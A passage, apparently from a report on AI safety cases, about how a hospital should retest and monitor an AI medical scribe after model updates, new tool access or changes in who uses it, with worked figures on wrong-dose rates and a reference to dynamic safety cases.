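| Error rate of the speech recognition | Keep it, since that software is the same |
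| Tests that the software removes the examination section after telephone calls | Rerun them, since the new model may put findings under another heading |
| Tests of the program that compares doses with the prescription | Rerun them, since the new model may write "1 g" instead of "1,000 mg" |
| Rates of wrong doses and omissions in drafts | Measure them again |
| The LLM judge's miss rate | Measure it again on the new model's notes, which may contain different errors |
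| Share of errors that doctors catch | Measure it again, since the new errors may be harder to spot |

The hospital can also reuse the recorded consultations from its earlier tests and the lists of facts that each note should contain. These are slow to prepare, so the second round of testing should take much less work than the first.

Without such recordings, the hospital would have to gather evidence from ordinary use after each update, and the next update might arrive before it had enough. Showing that the scribe meets the hospital's limit of one wrong dose in 2,000 drafts takes about 6,000 drafts with no wrong doses, which is 44 days of use at 50,000 notes a year. If the supplier changed the model every two months, the hospital would have adequate evidence for only about 17 days before the next change. The hospital therefore needs to test each new version on stored consultations before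 it switches, and it needs the old version to remain available until the tests are finished.

A new tool can introduce hazards even if the model stays the same. For example, if the hospital gave the scribe access to patients' records, the scribe would probably invent fewer names, but it could copy a medicine that the patient stopped taking last year into today's note. The earlier error rates would not cover this hazard, because the scribe previously had no old list to copy from. The hospital has to update its hazard log before it decides which tests to repeat.

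Changes in who uses the application are easier to miss, because nobody has to install anything. Physiotherapists might start using a scribe that the hospital tested only with doctors, or a clinic might see more patients who speak through an interpreter. The supplier won't send a notice of these changes, so the hospital has to monitor who uses the scribe and for what. It could set limits in advance, for example by requiring new tests when a group missing from the original evidence accounts for more than 5% of consultations. If errors in that group could be severe, the hospital should test before allowing the use.

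Lee and colleagues at CSIRO describe proposals for "dynamic" safety cases, in which software links claims to live measurements and helps people revise the case when the measurements change. The hospital could track how often doctors correct a dose in a draft. If the rate rose from one draft in 400 to one in 150, the hospital would need to review its claim about doses. It would also need to review the claim if the rate fell to one in 1,000, because the fall could mean either that the scribe had improved or that the doctors had stopped checking. The hospital could find out which by having a pharmacist compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.
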